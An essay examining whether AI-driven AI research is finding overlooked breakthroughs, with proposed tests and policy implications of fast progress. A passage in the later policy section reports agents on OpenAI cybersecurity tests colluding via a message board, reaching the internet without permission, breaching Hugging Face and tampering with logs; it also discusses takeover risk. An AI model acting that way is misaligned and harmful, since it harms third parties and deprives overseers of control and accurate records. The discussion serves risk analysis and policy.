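Particular improvements can help show whether AI is finding ideas that people missed. One of the best documented comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. In May 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve had made one matrix multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut the total training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The overall gain was small because the routine took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

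An April note by METR (2026) lists two later cases. TTT-Discover also sped up programs for GPUs, and autoresearch sped up the training of a small chatbot called nanochat. A July note by METR (2026) warns that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that people mostly report successes.

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a fairer comparison because it keeps a public record of improvements by people and by AI. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as they can. Since May 2024, 82 successive improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The average improvement was only 4.4%, which fits the steady-succession model.

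Based on interviews and an AI model's judgement, METR estimated that each 1% gain had taken people about 16 hours, most of them spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. When METR set six AI models to work on the contest, the models made only small contributions.

AI agents did better in a separate part of the contest, where the goal is to reach the target error in fewer training steps. The agents could change the optimizer and a few other settings, but not the design of the network. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on Claude and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks and reduced the number of steps from a human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. This 2% reduction took about 14,000 hours of GPU time, so it looks more like the result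 of persistent trial and error than of good research taste.

Newer models have narrowed the gap to a much better human record. In a later test by Prime Intellect, the baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap. Its gains slowed sharply, from 280 steps on the first day to 284 over the following week or so. The next best model, Claude Opus 5, closed 54% of the gap.

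An agent that gets most of the way to the human record in nine days could speed up research. But it hasn't shown that people missed anything important, because they had already found something better. The contest is also unlikely to produce an idea as big as the transformer, since the rules for this part don't allow new network designs. Wen and colleagues found that some gains from new optimizers shrink in larger models, so the 17% saving here may be smaller for a company training such models.

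If AI were uncovering a large stock of overlooked methods, discoveries in general should be speeding up. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at public records up to August and found that discoveries had accelerated sharply in software vulnerabilities and somewhat in mathematics. It found no dramatic acceleration in optimizations, the category closest to AI research. But companies may be keeping their best methods secret, and the records end before OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October.

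### Are the models having better ideas?

AI now does very well on research work that a computer can grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. The length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

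Results are weaker on work that takes more judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards applied to human work. In October, the two best models averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task.

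On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A researcher with these habits would be bad at finding overlooked breakthroughs, which often look unpromising at first and may need several attempts. Still, reusing existing ideas isn't always a weakness, since FlashAttention combined known techniques.

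Epoch mostly studies AI trends, so a model's performance on Epoch's tasks may not predict how well it improves a training run, where it can test one idea after another and see whether the error falls. That would help explain how Anthropic could double its pace with AI that doesn't meet the standard for an Epoch employee.

One of Anthropic's researchers gave METR a more direct explanation. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they try far more of them. These unused ideas count as part of the stock of available ideas, but researchers had already thought of them and decided they probably weren't worth the time. Faster implementation can produce many small gains of this kind even if researchers haven't overlooked any breakthroughs.

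According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". If so, most of the speed-up has come from AI helping people carry out their own ideas. The pace of progress can apparently double even if AI finds few or no breakthroughs that people missed. This is evidence that the steady-succession model is compatible with a substantial gain, but it's only weak evidence about how many breakthroughs a superintelligence would find.

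The size of the gain doesn't show which model is right either. If algorithms improved three times as fast for a full year, Anthropic made three years of algorithmic progress in one. The history of language models suggests that overlooked ideas are worth about two years of progress, so AI could in principle have produced the whole acceleration by finding them. In that case, progress should slow once they run out. Faster routine work could also have produced the two extra years, and the pace would then depend more on labour and compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details behind that judgement.

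## What tests would tell the two models apart?

To tell the two models apart, researchers would have to measure how long ideas stay undiscovered after they become possible to find, or how many such ideas there are now. Nobody can observe either directly, but five tests could give indirect evidence, and people have already run rough versions of each.

### Dating past ideas

The estimate that the transformer came one to three years late depended partly on which earlier techniques its inventors needed. In a proper lag test, researchers would settle such questions before looking at any results. They might decide that an idea was possible in a given year if a team could make it beat that year's best method within 100 trial runs, using only the chips, text and published techniques of the time. They would then try the idea under the conditions of 2016, 2015, 2014 and so on until it stopped working,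 and count the lag from the earliest year it worked.

Famous ideas are a biased sample, so it would be better to test how early each component of a current language model would have worked. If the steady-succession model is right, most components should have started working only about a year before people found them. If the missed-breakthrough model is right, many should have worked several years before people found them, including some of the most valuable.

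Testing early innovations under the limits of older hardware would take little compute. One modern AI chip could train the smaller of the original transformers in a few hours, and researchers could imitate older chips by limiting memory and speed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* comes fairly close to such a test, since it retrained an LSTM of the kind available in 2012 alongside early and modern transformers. But it used recent web text and didn't recreate the computers of earlier years, so it compares the methods without showing when each could first have worked.

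It also shows how much the answer could depend on the rules. Adam, the usual procedure for adjusting a transformer's numbers, appeared only in December 2014, so a team testing whether the transformer was possible in 2013 would have to use an older procedure, stochastic gradient descent. The researchers found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer this way when each adjustment used more than 128 examples. Yet they cite a 2025 study in which the right settings left very little difference between the two procedures. The transformer may have been possible in 2013 with those settings, but a team that didn't find them in its 100 runs might conclude that it wasn't.

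Hindsight is therefore the main flaw. People who know that an idea works will keep working on it long after a researcher in 2013 would have given up, and they already know roughly which settings to try. Limiting the number of trial runs reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

Like the historical record, lag tests are biased towards ideas that somebody has found, and this can make lags look much too short. Suppose ten ideas become available each year, and people find half of them after one year and the other half after 20. After ten years, 100 ideas have become available and people have found 45, all with a lag of one year. A historian would conclude that lags are short, although the true average is ten and a half years and most ideas are still unfound. The transformer is only nine and a half years old, so no idea that builds on it can yet have a measured lag longer than that.

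### Replaying history

A replay test could avoid the hindsight problem by using an AI that has never heard of a past discovery. Researchers would train the AI only on text from before the discovery, limit its experiments to the compute available at the time, and see whether it makes the discovery. They could use as much modern compute as they liked to train the AI.

For the transformer, researchers might train separate AIs on text up to the end of 2013, 2014, 2015 and 2016. If people had simply overlooked the idea, a good enough AI should find it from the 2014 text. If only the AI trained on the 2016 text succeeds, something published after 2014 was probably necessary, as the steady-succession model predicts.

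Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether an AI trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Patel's version, with text only up to 1700, would be a much harder test of ability but would tell us less about lags, because much of the mathematics and physics Einstein used didn't exist yet.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. They hope models like this will eventually show whether an AI can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. talkie is still far from being able to do this. It had never seen computer programs in training, and when given a few examples, it could only write one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. Its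 best result was to reverse a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. If it failed to invent the helicopter, we would therefore learn nothing about whether people in 1930 could have invented it.

Later knowledge also leaked into talkie, which knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This can happen because some documents carry the wrong date and old books may have modern introductions or footnotes. Modern software for reading scanned pages also sometimes inserts modern facts. Older software avoids this but makes so many mistakes that training on its output gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to teach talkie to hold a conversation, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after this training.

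*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports similar trouble. The model's makers filtered the text extensively, but some later knowledge got through, partly because of small traces in the documents' metadata. They also found that scores on standard tests depend heavily on whether the questions use the language of the period. An AI might therefore fail a replay test because the question's wording is unfamiliar, or pass because the question gives too much away. For example, asking for "a translation network that doesn't read word by word" reveals much of the idea behind the transformer.

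A much easier test is to ask an existing AI to ignore what it knows about later research. *BackTrend* (2026) tested whether AI systems could pick out early signs of 25 AI research topics that later became established, using only evidence up to the end of 2023. For models that answered from memory, the researchers could only ask them to respect the cutoff, so later knowledge may have leaked into the answers. Every system scored poorly, even though any leakage should have raised the scores. This is mild evidence against the view that existing papers make the next breakthroughs obvious to a well-read AI, though the test covered only spotting promising topics, not finding methods that work.

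A more thorough approach is to make the AI forget an algorithm and test whether it can reinvent it. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to stop recalling a well-known algorithm, then gave them a programming problem that needed it or something equally fast. They repeated this for 20 algorithms, with 128 attempts per model for each. The models often reinvented Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. Without help, the best model reinvented 11 of the 20 algorithms, and none of the models reinvented the other nine, which included Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. With a general hint about the approach, the best model reinvented 14.

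These models are tiny compared with the best current ones, so their failures are weak evidence about superintelligence. The failures may not even reflect a lack of ideas, because success rates still fell by 19–39% when Zhao and colleagues removed no knowledge from the models and only stopped them from writing the algorithm's name. The successes are hard to interpret too, because a model that has lost an algorithm may retain many later ideas that grew out of it.

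AI companies could run a cleaner test using methods they haven't published. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest training AI systems to do research on tasks such as predicting the best breakthroughs of the past six months from older information. The answers to questions about unpublished methods couldn't have leaked onto the web, but a company would have to keep its internal documents out of the training text. It would also need a fair way to judge predictions that were good but different from what its staff had done.

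*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from ARIA, the UK's funding agency for ambitious research, avoids the problem in another way. It tests AI in invented universes with newly made-up laws of nature that no AI can have read about. These tests can measure an AI's ability, but an invented universe has no history of human discoveries, so they can't show whether people miss things unless human scientists get the same puzzles.

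### Comparing what two companies found

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation can estimate how many ideas there are to find if two companies search independently and keep their results secret.

Suppose company A finds n1 ideas, company B finds n2, and m ideas are on both lists. B has found a share m / n1 of A's ideas. If B is equally likely to find any idea, it has also found that share of all the ideas within reach, so

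**total ideas ≈ n1 × n2 / m**

If the companies list 20 and 25 ideas, with 10 in common, the total is 20 × 25 / 10 = 50. Together they have found 20 + 25 − 10 = 35 different ideas, which leaves 15 unfound. If they have only two in common, the total is 250, of which they have found 43 and missed 207.

If the lists cover five years of work, 15 unfound ideas would be worth about two years of the companies' combined progress, and 207 would be worth 24 years. A large overlap therefore supports the steady-succession model, and a small overlap supports the missed-breakthrough model.

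The estimate is usually too low because some ideas are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 ideas. Each company has a 90% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones but only a 10% chance for each of the 80 hard ones. On average, each company finds 26 ideas, and 17 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of 40. The companies have found 35, so five seem to be left, but there are actually 65. The estimate also leaves out ideas that neither company could ever find, and those may matter most for superintelligence.

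Ideas also spread between companies when staff change jobs or read the same published papers, which lowers the estimate further. Specialisation raises it. If two companies split the field and each found everything in its own half, they would have no ideas in common, and the formula would imply an infinite number of unfound ideas. The count also gives a minor refinement the same weight as the transformer. An evaluator with access to several companies could reduce some of these problems by recording how much each idea helped and where it came from. The evaluator would also have to decide when two similar methods count as the same idea.

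AI systems provide a rough version of this test. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models worked separately on the NanoGPT optimizer contest, without internet access. Almost all of them found the same winning ideas. That may be because there was little else to find, but the models had also probably read many of the same papers in training, and all their ideas resembled published ones. People had already done better than the best model, so the models hadn't found everything, though some of the gap may come from better tuning of the same ideas.

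### Comparing better and average researchers

A company could measure how much difference ability makes by giving teams of average researchers and equally large teams of its best researchers the same chips, problem and deadline. It would then score each team's methods on a larger network than the ones the team had used for testing.

A useful test would compare teams at three or more levels of ability. If the steady-succession model is right, the best team can still win by wasting fewer experiments, but this advantage should level off as ability rises, so the gap between good and best teams should be smaller than the gap between average and good ones. If the missed-breakthrough model is right, the gap should not shrink in this way, because each step up in ability should bring more overlooked ideas within reach.

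For people, the main evidence is a small survey by Kokotajlo and Lifland. AI company researchers guessed that a staff as good as the company's best person would make progress 6.25 times as fast as an average staff. Better choice of experiments accounted for nearly two thirds of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected about four times.

In an informal Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median estimate was that ten times as much compute would make research only 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers gave a median of 1.18 times. Combined with the survey answers about staff, these estimates imply that a company would gain more from an outstanding staff than from ten times the compute. But different people answered the two questions, and many of those asked about compute may do research that doesn't need much of it.

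Nobody in the survey had seen a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best researcher. The best researchers may also look better than they are because they get more compute, stronger colleagues and more promising projects. A fair comparison would have to assign these at random. Kokotajlo and Lifland also guess that perfect choice of experiments could be worth at least 1,000 times as much as the best human's choice, but eight opinions about human researchers can't establish that.

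Random assignment is easier with AI. Prime Intellect gave each model the same eight chips, the same starting program and the same goal, for 153 runs in all. After 24 hours, the best run by Claude Fable 5 had saved 280 training steps, while the median model's best run had saved about 100. The gap is larger when measured in time. GPT-5.6 Sol had not matched Fable's first-day result after 6.1 days, so Fable reached that level more than six times as fast. Runs vary a lot by chance, but Fable and Claude Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models after the same number of experiments.

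The stronger models mostly had the same ideas as the weaker ones but tested them more carefully. Weak models gave up on an idea after one bad result or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful method this way. Strong models repeated borderline experiments and retested rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. One late retest saved 31 steps. Fable also tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together.

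A large difference in ability between teams doesn't by itself support the missed-breakthrough model. The best teams may only be better at getting small gains out of ideas that everybody has. To find out, researchers would have to record whether those teams used ideas that the others never considered.

Comparing successive generations of AI is another test. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) found that leading models struggled to reproduce people's improvements to NanoGPT, even with detailed explanations of the changes. About a year later, models were finding similar improvements unaided. If future models with the same compute start to find methods unlike anything in the literature, that would be much better evidence for overlooked breakthroughs.

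### Seeing whether the gains run out

In a depletion test, a company would keep a dated record of every improvement its AI found and how much each one helped in full-sized training runs. It would also use the lag test to estimate when each improvement first became possible. If the missed-breakthrough model is right, the gains should start large and then dwindle, and many should have been usable years before the AI found them. If the steady-succession model is right, the gains should be mostly smaller and only recently possible, and they should keep coming at a pace set by labour and experiments.

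METR's April analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun shows what such a record might look like. A METR researcher, with help from Claude, sorted 77 successive improvements by where the idea came from and how original it was. Ideas taken directly from existing papers or software made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted ideas contributed a factor of 3, and new inventions contributed a factor of only 1.6. The early improvements mostly brought the program up to date with published research. Only one of the first 20 was a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

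The contest began with a large backlog of ideas, and contestants used much of it before they started inventing new ones. But the backlog existed because the original program was old. It consisted of ideas other researchers already knew, not undiscovered breakthroughs. A company would see a similar burst of progress if it adopted many neglected but well-known methods after AI made programming much easier.

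AI agents shared the credit for four of the 77 improvements, and none of the four was especially original. METR notes that they looked much like recent human contributions, so these four cases can't show that AI's ideas are shallower than people's. One agent, Station, did discover that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months, a small problem that people had missed.

Small contests can produce methods that matter at full scale. Muon, an optimizer that a person introduced in the third record, was later used to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Other gains may shrink or disappear in larger networks, so a burst of contest records isn't enough to show a burst in AI progress.

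A slowdown can also mislead. Fable's gains slowed sharply after the first day, but returns on any one fixed problem usually shrink. Across a company, each new AI might start another burst of gains by finding ideas that the previous one couldn't, and together these bursts could look like steady progress. The doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic would therefore be more informative if the company also recorded which AI found each improvement and whether an older one had already tried to find it.

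| Test | If the steady-succession model is right | If the missed-breakthrough model is right | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag: try old ideas under the conditions of earlier years | Most stop working about a year before people found them | Many work several years earlier, including very valuable ones | Hindsight helps the testers, and unfound ideas have no measured lag |
| Replay: train an AI on text from before a discovery | It succeeds only with text from shortly before the real date | It succeeds with text from years earlier | Later knowledge leaks in, and a weak AI fails either way |
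| Overlap: compare two companies' secret lists | Most ideas are on both lists | Few ideas are on both lists | Easy ideas make the number left unfound look too small |
| Ability: give better and average researchers the same compute | The advantage levels off, and the winners use familiar ideas | The advantage keeps growing, and the winners use ideas others never considered | Nobody can yet test ability far above the human range |
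| Depletion: track the improvements that AI finds | Mostly small gains, newly possible, at a pace set by labour and experiments | A burst of large gains, possible for years, which then dwindles | Cheap labour can cause a burst, and new AIs can hide a decline |

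## What follows if the gains are modest, and if they are enormous?

Governments and AI companies will have to choose policies before anybody has run these tests properly. They most need to know how much time they would have, for example how long it would take to make five years of AI progress at the old pace. For scale, Patel points out that in only about three years, AI went from being unable to reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026.

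| Pace of AI progress | Time for the first year's worth | Time for all five years' worth | Time for the fifth year's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the old pace | 6 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| 10 times the old pace | 5 weeks | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| 50 times the old pace | 1 week | 5 weeks | 1 week |
| 10 times for three months, then the old pace | 5 weeks | 33 months | 12 months |
| Accelerating, with each doubling of efficiency taking 76% as long as the last | 10 months | 18 months | 2 weeks |

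We would expect a one-off burst if superintelligence used up the available ideas and then had to wait for more compute. In this example, the burst covers two and a half years of progress in three months, and the next two and a half years of progress take thirty months. Five years of progress therefore takes slightly longer than it would with a steady doubling. The example also assumes a large burst, since the overlooked ideas in language models seemed to be worth at most about one and a quarter years of overall progress.

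The accelerating case follows a calculation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper is a warning with 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The calculation starts when AI does all AI research. If r is about 1.4, as past data suggest, and there is no other bottleneck, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The first year's worth of progress would take nearly ten months and the fifth about two weeks, so most of the time available for a response would pass while the speed-up still looked modest. The calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data, so it is better treated as a fast case than as a forecast.

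### How big a lead the first developer gets

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best private ones by about four months. If AI progress doubles in speed, a rival four months behind lacks what used to be eight months of progress, and AI companies have often closed gaps of that size. At ten times the old pace, the same rival lacks what used to be more than three years of progress, roughly the difference between the AI of 2023 and the AI of 2026. At fifty times, it would lack nearly 17 years of progress at the old pace, though software might reach its limits first.

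According to the warning, this is dangerous because laws, courts and rival armies can restrain a powerful actor only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute" everybody else. A state might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberattacks. Rivals who expected this might strike first or threaten to.

A burst would give the leader a large but brief advantage. Suppose the rival's AI becomes equally good four months after the leader's, and the rival then gets its own three-month burst. The gap grows to about two years and seven months of progress and stays there for a month. Seven months after the leader's burst began, the gap is back to four months' worth. The leader would have to do something decisive within that time. Hacking might be fast enough, but a new weapon needs tests, materials and a factory, and Chan and colleagues accept that even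 superhuman AI might not speed those up much.

### Do controls on chips still work?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Both policies work best if AI progress depends mainly on compute. Better algorithms have recently cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips needs a little over two years of algorithmic progress to match what the leader can do now, and the leader will have advanced further by then.

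Large gains on existing hardware weaken these controls. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. After five years' worth of algorithmic progress, an equally capable model would need only about 4 × 10^23. Lawmakers would have thirty months to lower the threshold if algorithms improved at twice the old pace, but only about five weeks at fifty times the old pace. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* therefore recommends that regulators also monitor companies' research and test the most powerful models they use internally.

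Chips would still matter in a software explosion, because they determine how many AI researchers a company can run. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10^13 tokens a day. If a day of research takes 500,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A rival with a hundredth of the compute could run 200,000, still far more than the thousands of people who now work at the leading companies. Export controls would keep such a rival behind, but it might still gain dangerous capabilities.

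If the overlooked ideas are scale-dependent, like the transformer, a country with few chips would gain less from them, so the controls would be more useful than this example suggests.

### What a thief could carry away

Suppose a company's private methods consist of twenty improvements that each make training 1.2 times as efficient. Together they make training 38 times as efficient, but a thief who learns three of them gains a factor of only 1.7. If the company instead has one overlooked idea worth a factor of 38, a single employee who remembers it could give a rival the whole advantage. Ideas are therefore worth more to thieves on the missed-breakthrough model. A stolen copy of an AI researcher would be valuable on either model, since it could help the thief work out the ideas they didn't steal.

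AI companies are not well protected against hackers. In July 2026 the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts (Harjas, 2026, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*). A government's hackers could presumably do more.

Theft is also a safety problem, because a company with a large lead can slow down and still stay ahead. Suppose the leader starts four months ahead and then advances at ten times the old pace for six months, while its rival continues at the old pace. The leader would then be almost five years ahead and could stop for that long before the rival caught up. If somebody stole its models and methods on the last day, it could hardly stop at all without being overtaken.

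Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, makes a similar argument as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He wants AI companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he thinks China could steal a superintelligence partway through an intelligence explosion, and companies would lose a lot by slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and that the risk of an AI takeover in that time is closer to 10% than 1%.

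If algorithms supply half of AI progress, pausing them while compute keeps growing would still let AI improve at about half the old pace. The length of the pause matters more than the size of the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the pause as lasting until both security and alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) are ready. Companies know roughly how to improve their security, but nobody knows how long alignment would take.

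Better secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge what the companies are doing. Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment are an example. Auditors working inside the companies are a reasonable compromise, since they can see the secrets without publishing them.

### Is there time to test each generation?

Suppose each generation of AI represents a year of progress at the old pace, and that testing one properly takes eight weeks. At twice the old pace, the company has six months between generations, which is more than enough time to finish the tests. At ten times the old pace, the next generation arrives three weeks before the tests are done. At fifty times, the company has built about seven newer generations by the time the tests are done.

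AI could speed up the tests, and safety research in general. If the missed-breakthrough model is right and thousands of people have overlooked good ideas for making AI more capable, the smaller number working on safety have probably overlooked some too, and a superintelligence might find them. However, while researchers can easily check whether a new method lowers prediction error, it's much harder to check a claim that a system smarter than they are will behave well when nobody is watching, especially if a similar system did the research.

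Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that using AI to improve AI would probably accelerate dangerous work more than the work that reduces danger, which includes slow processes such as discussion within a company. He adds that bigger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A single AI with bad aims could also corrupt all its successors.

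An incident in July 2026 shows what people might learn from moderately powerful systems. OpenAI gave more than a thousand AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models.

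In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive worries that a more capable swarm of this kind could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to show what goes wrong, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

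Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast behind *AI 2027*, thinks a year or two is far too little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. On that view, a country can't gain enough time by itself, and an agreement with China is probably necessary. Christiano doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and says the hope is that AI will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion.

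These estimates of the time needed are guesses, but the choice of policy depends heavily on them. If Amodei is right, a modest slowdown would make a doubling in the pace of progress manageable, but if Lifland is right, even the old pace may have been too fast.

### Can laws keep up?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the past century's technology arriving in ten years, with politics speeding up to match. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

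Politics wouldn't speed up to match technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a world where technology advances at its normal speed but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also give a small example from 2020, when the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the first covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to announce such meetings 15 days ahead. If technology advanced ten times faster, a month's delay would span ten months of progress at the old pace. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, which would span over thirty years of progress.

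So lawmakers would have to write the rules in advance and bring them into force when certain signs appear. Chan and colleagues recommend this, but point out that existing reporting laws either don't properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what to measure. They suggest requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest placing auditors inside the companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the same paper by the research institute GovAI, also suggests limiting how fast capabilities grow.

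*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

A fixed wait is useful because it slows fast progress much more than slow progress. A 14-day wait adds at most 8% to a generation that takes six months, up to 40% to one that takes five weeks, and up to 200% to one that takes one week. An explosion requires generations to keep getting shorter, and the wait prevents them from taking less than two weeks. A 90-day wait would allow only four generations a year, but it could also lengthen a six-month cycle by half. The true delay would be smaller, since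 older models could keep working during the wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait for each generation of AI hopelessly inadequate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that superintelligence is six generations away once AI starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add twelve weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is about what Amodei hopes to gain and far less than Lifland thinks necessary.

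Waiting periods also limit the number of steps but not their size. If one overlooked idea made AI a hundred times as efficient, a company could obey the rule and still make years of progress in a single generation. GovAI's limit on the growth of capabilities would cover that case, but somebody would have to measure the growth. METR's data from Anthropic were consistent with a speed-up of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, so no regulator could have used them to tell whether the company had broken a limit of twice the old pace.

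### Does it matter whether there is an explosion?

The economist Noah Smith has come to doubt that people worried about AI safety should be arguing about an intelligence explosion at all. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes a debate in San Francisco almost entirely about whether AI will soon improve itself explosively and whether to slow down to prevent that. Smith gives both sides, including an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has become more expensive.

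Smith's doubt has considerable merit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were developed without an explosion. Even at twice the old pace, AI would make ten years of progress in the next five, so a capability that worries people in the fast case is likely to arrive in the slow case too. But many safeguards are slow to build, and an explosion could leave too little time for them. Six months is enough to test a model and perhaps pass an emergency law, but not to negotiate a treaty and set up the means to verify it.

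In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reach a calmer conclusion, arguing that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both had large effects.

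This is persuasive for most of the benefits, because a hospital can't adopt fifty years of new medicine in one year, however quickly AI invents it. It is less persuasive for the harms. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI designing both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time, so slow institutions could delay the vaccine far more than the virus. This supports building the resilience Kapoor and colleagues want, but it also means that the speed of AI research matters even if organisations are slow to use the results.

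### Choosing before anyone knows

To handle this uncertainty, the think tank RAND recommends that the United States spend money now on keeping its options open, for instance through compute monitoring, technology for verifying agreements, and crisis plans (as described in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). Some measures are useful whether AI progress is fast or slow, but others would be expensive mistakes if the guess about speed turned out wrong.

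| Measure | If the gains are modest | If the gains are enormous |
|---|---|---|
| Better security for models and methods | Protects a small lead but slows some work | May be what allows the leader to slow down |
| Auditors inside companies, and regular reports | Costs little | Gives the main early warning |
| Emergency plans and laws written in advance | Wastes some effort | Has to happen now, as there would be no time later |
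| A wait before new models do research | Costs little at 14 days, much more at 90 | Brakes hard, unless single steps are very large |
| Controls on chip exports | Can hold rivals back for years | Leave rivals with fewer AI workers, but perhaps enough |
| An immediate pause in AI research | Delays cures and may give up a lead for little benefit | Buys time that might not be available later |
| A race for a decisive lead | Sacrifices safety for an advantage that rivals can soon match | Risks war or loss of control |

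Security, auditing and planning look worthwhile whether the gains are modest or enormous, but they carry risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could use that power against every company except a favoured one, so the safeguards would have to apply to the regulator as well.

The ability to slow down is also distinct from the decision to do so. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats that ability as a separate requirement, alongside progress in safety and good measurement of risk. Building it now, for example by developing ways to verify a treaty or to shut down particular experiments in a data centre, requires much less sacrifice than a pause, and building it during an intelligence explosion would be hard.

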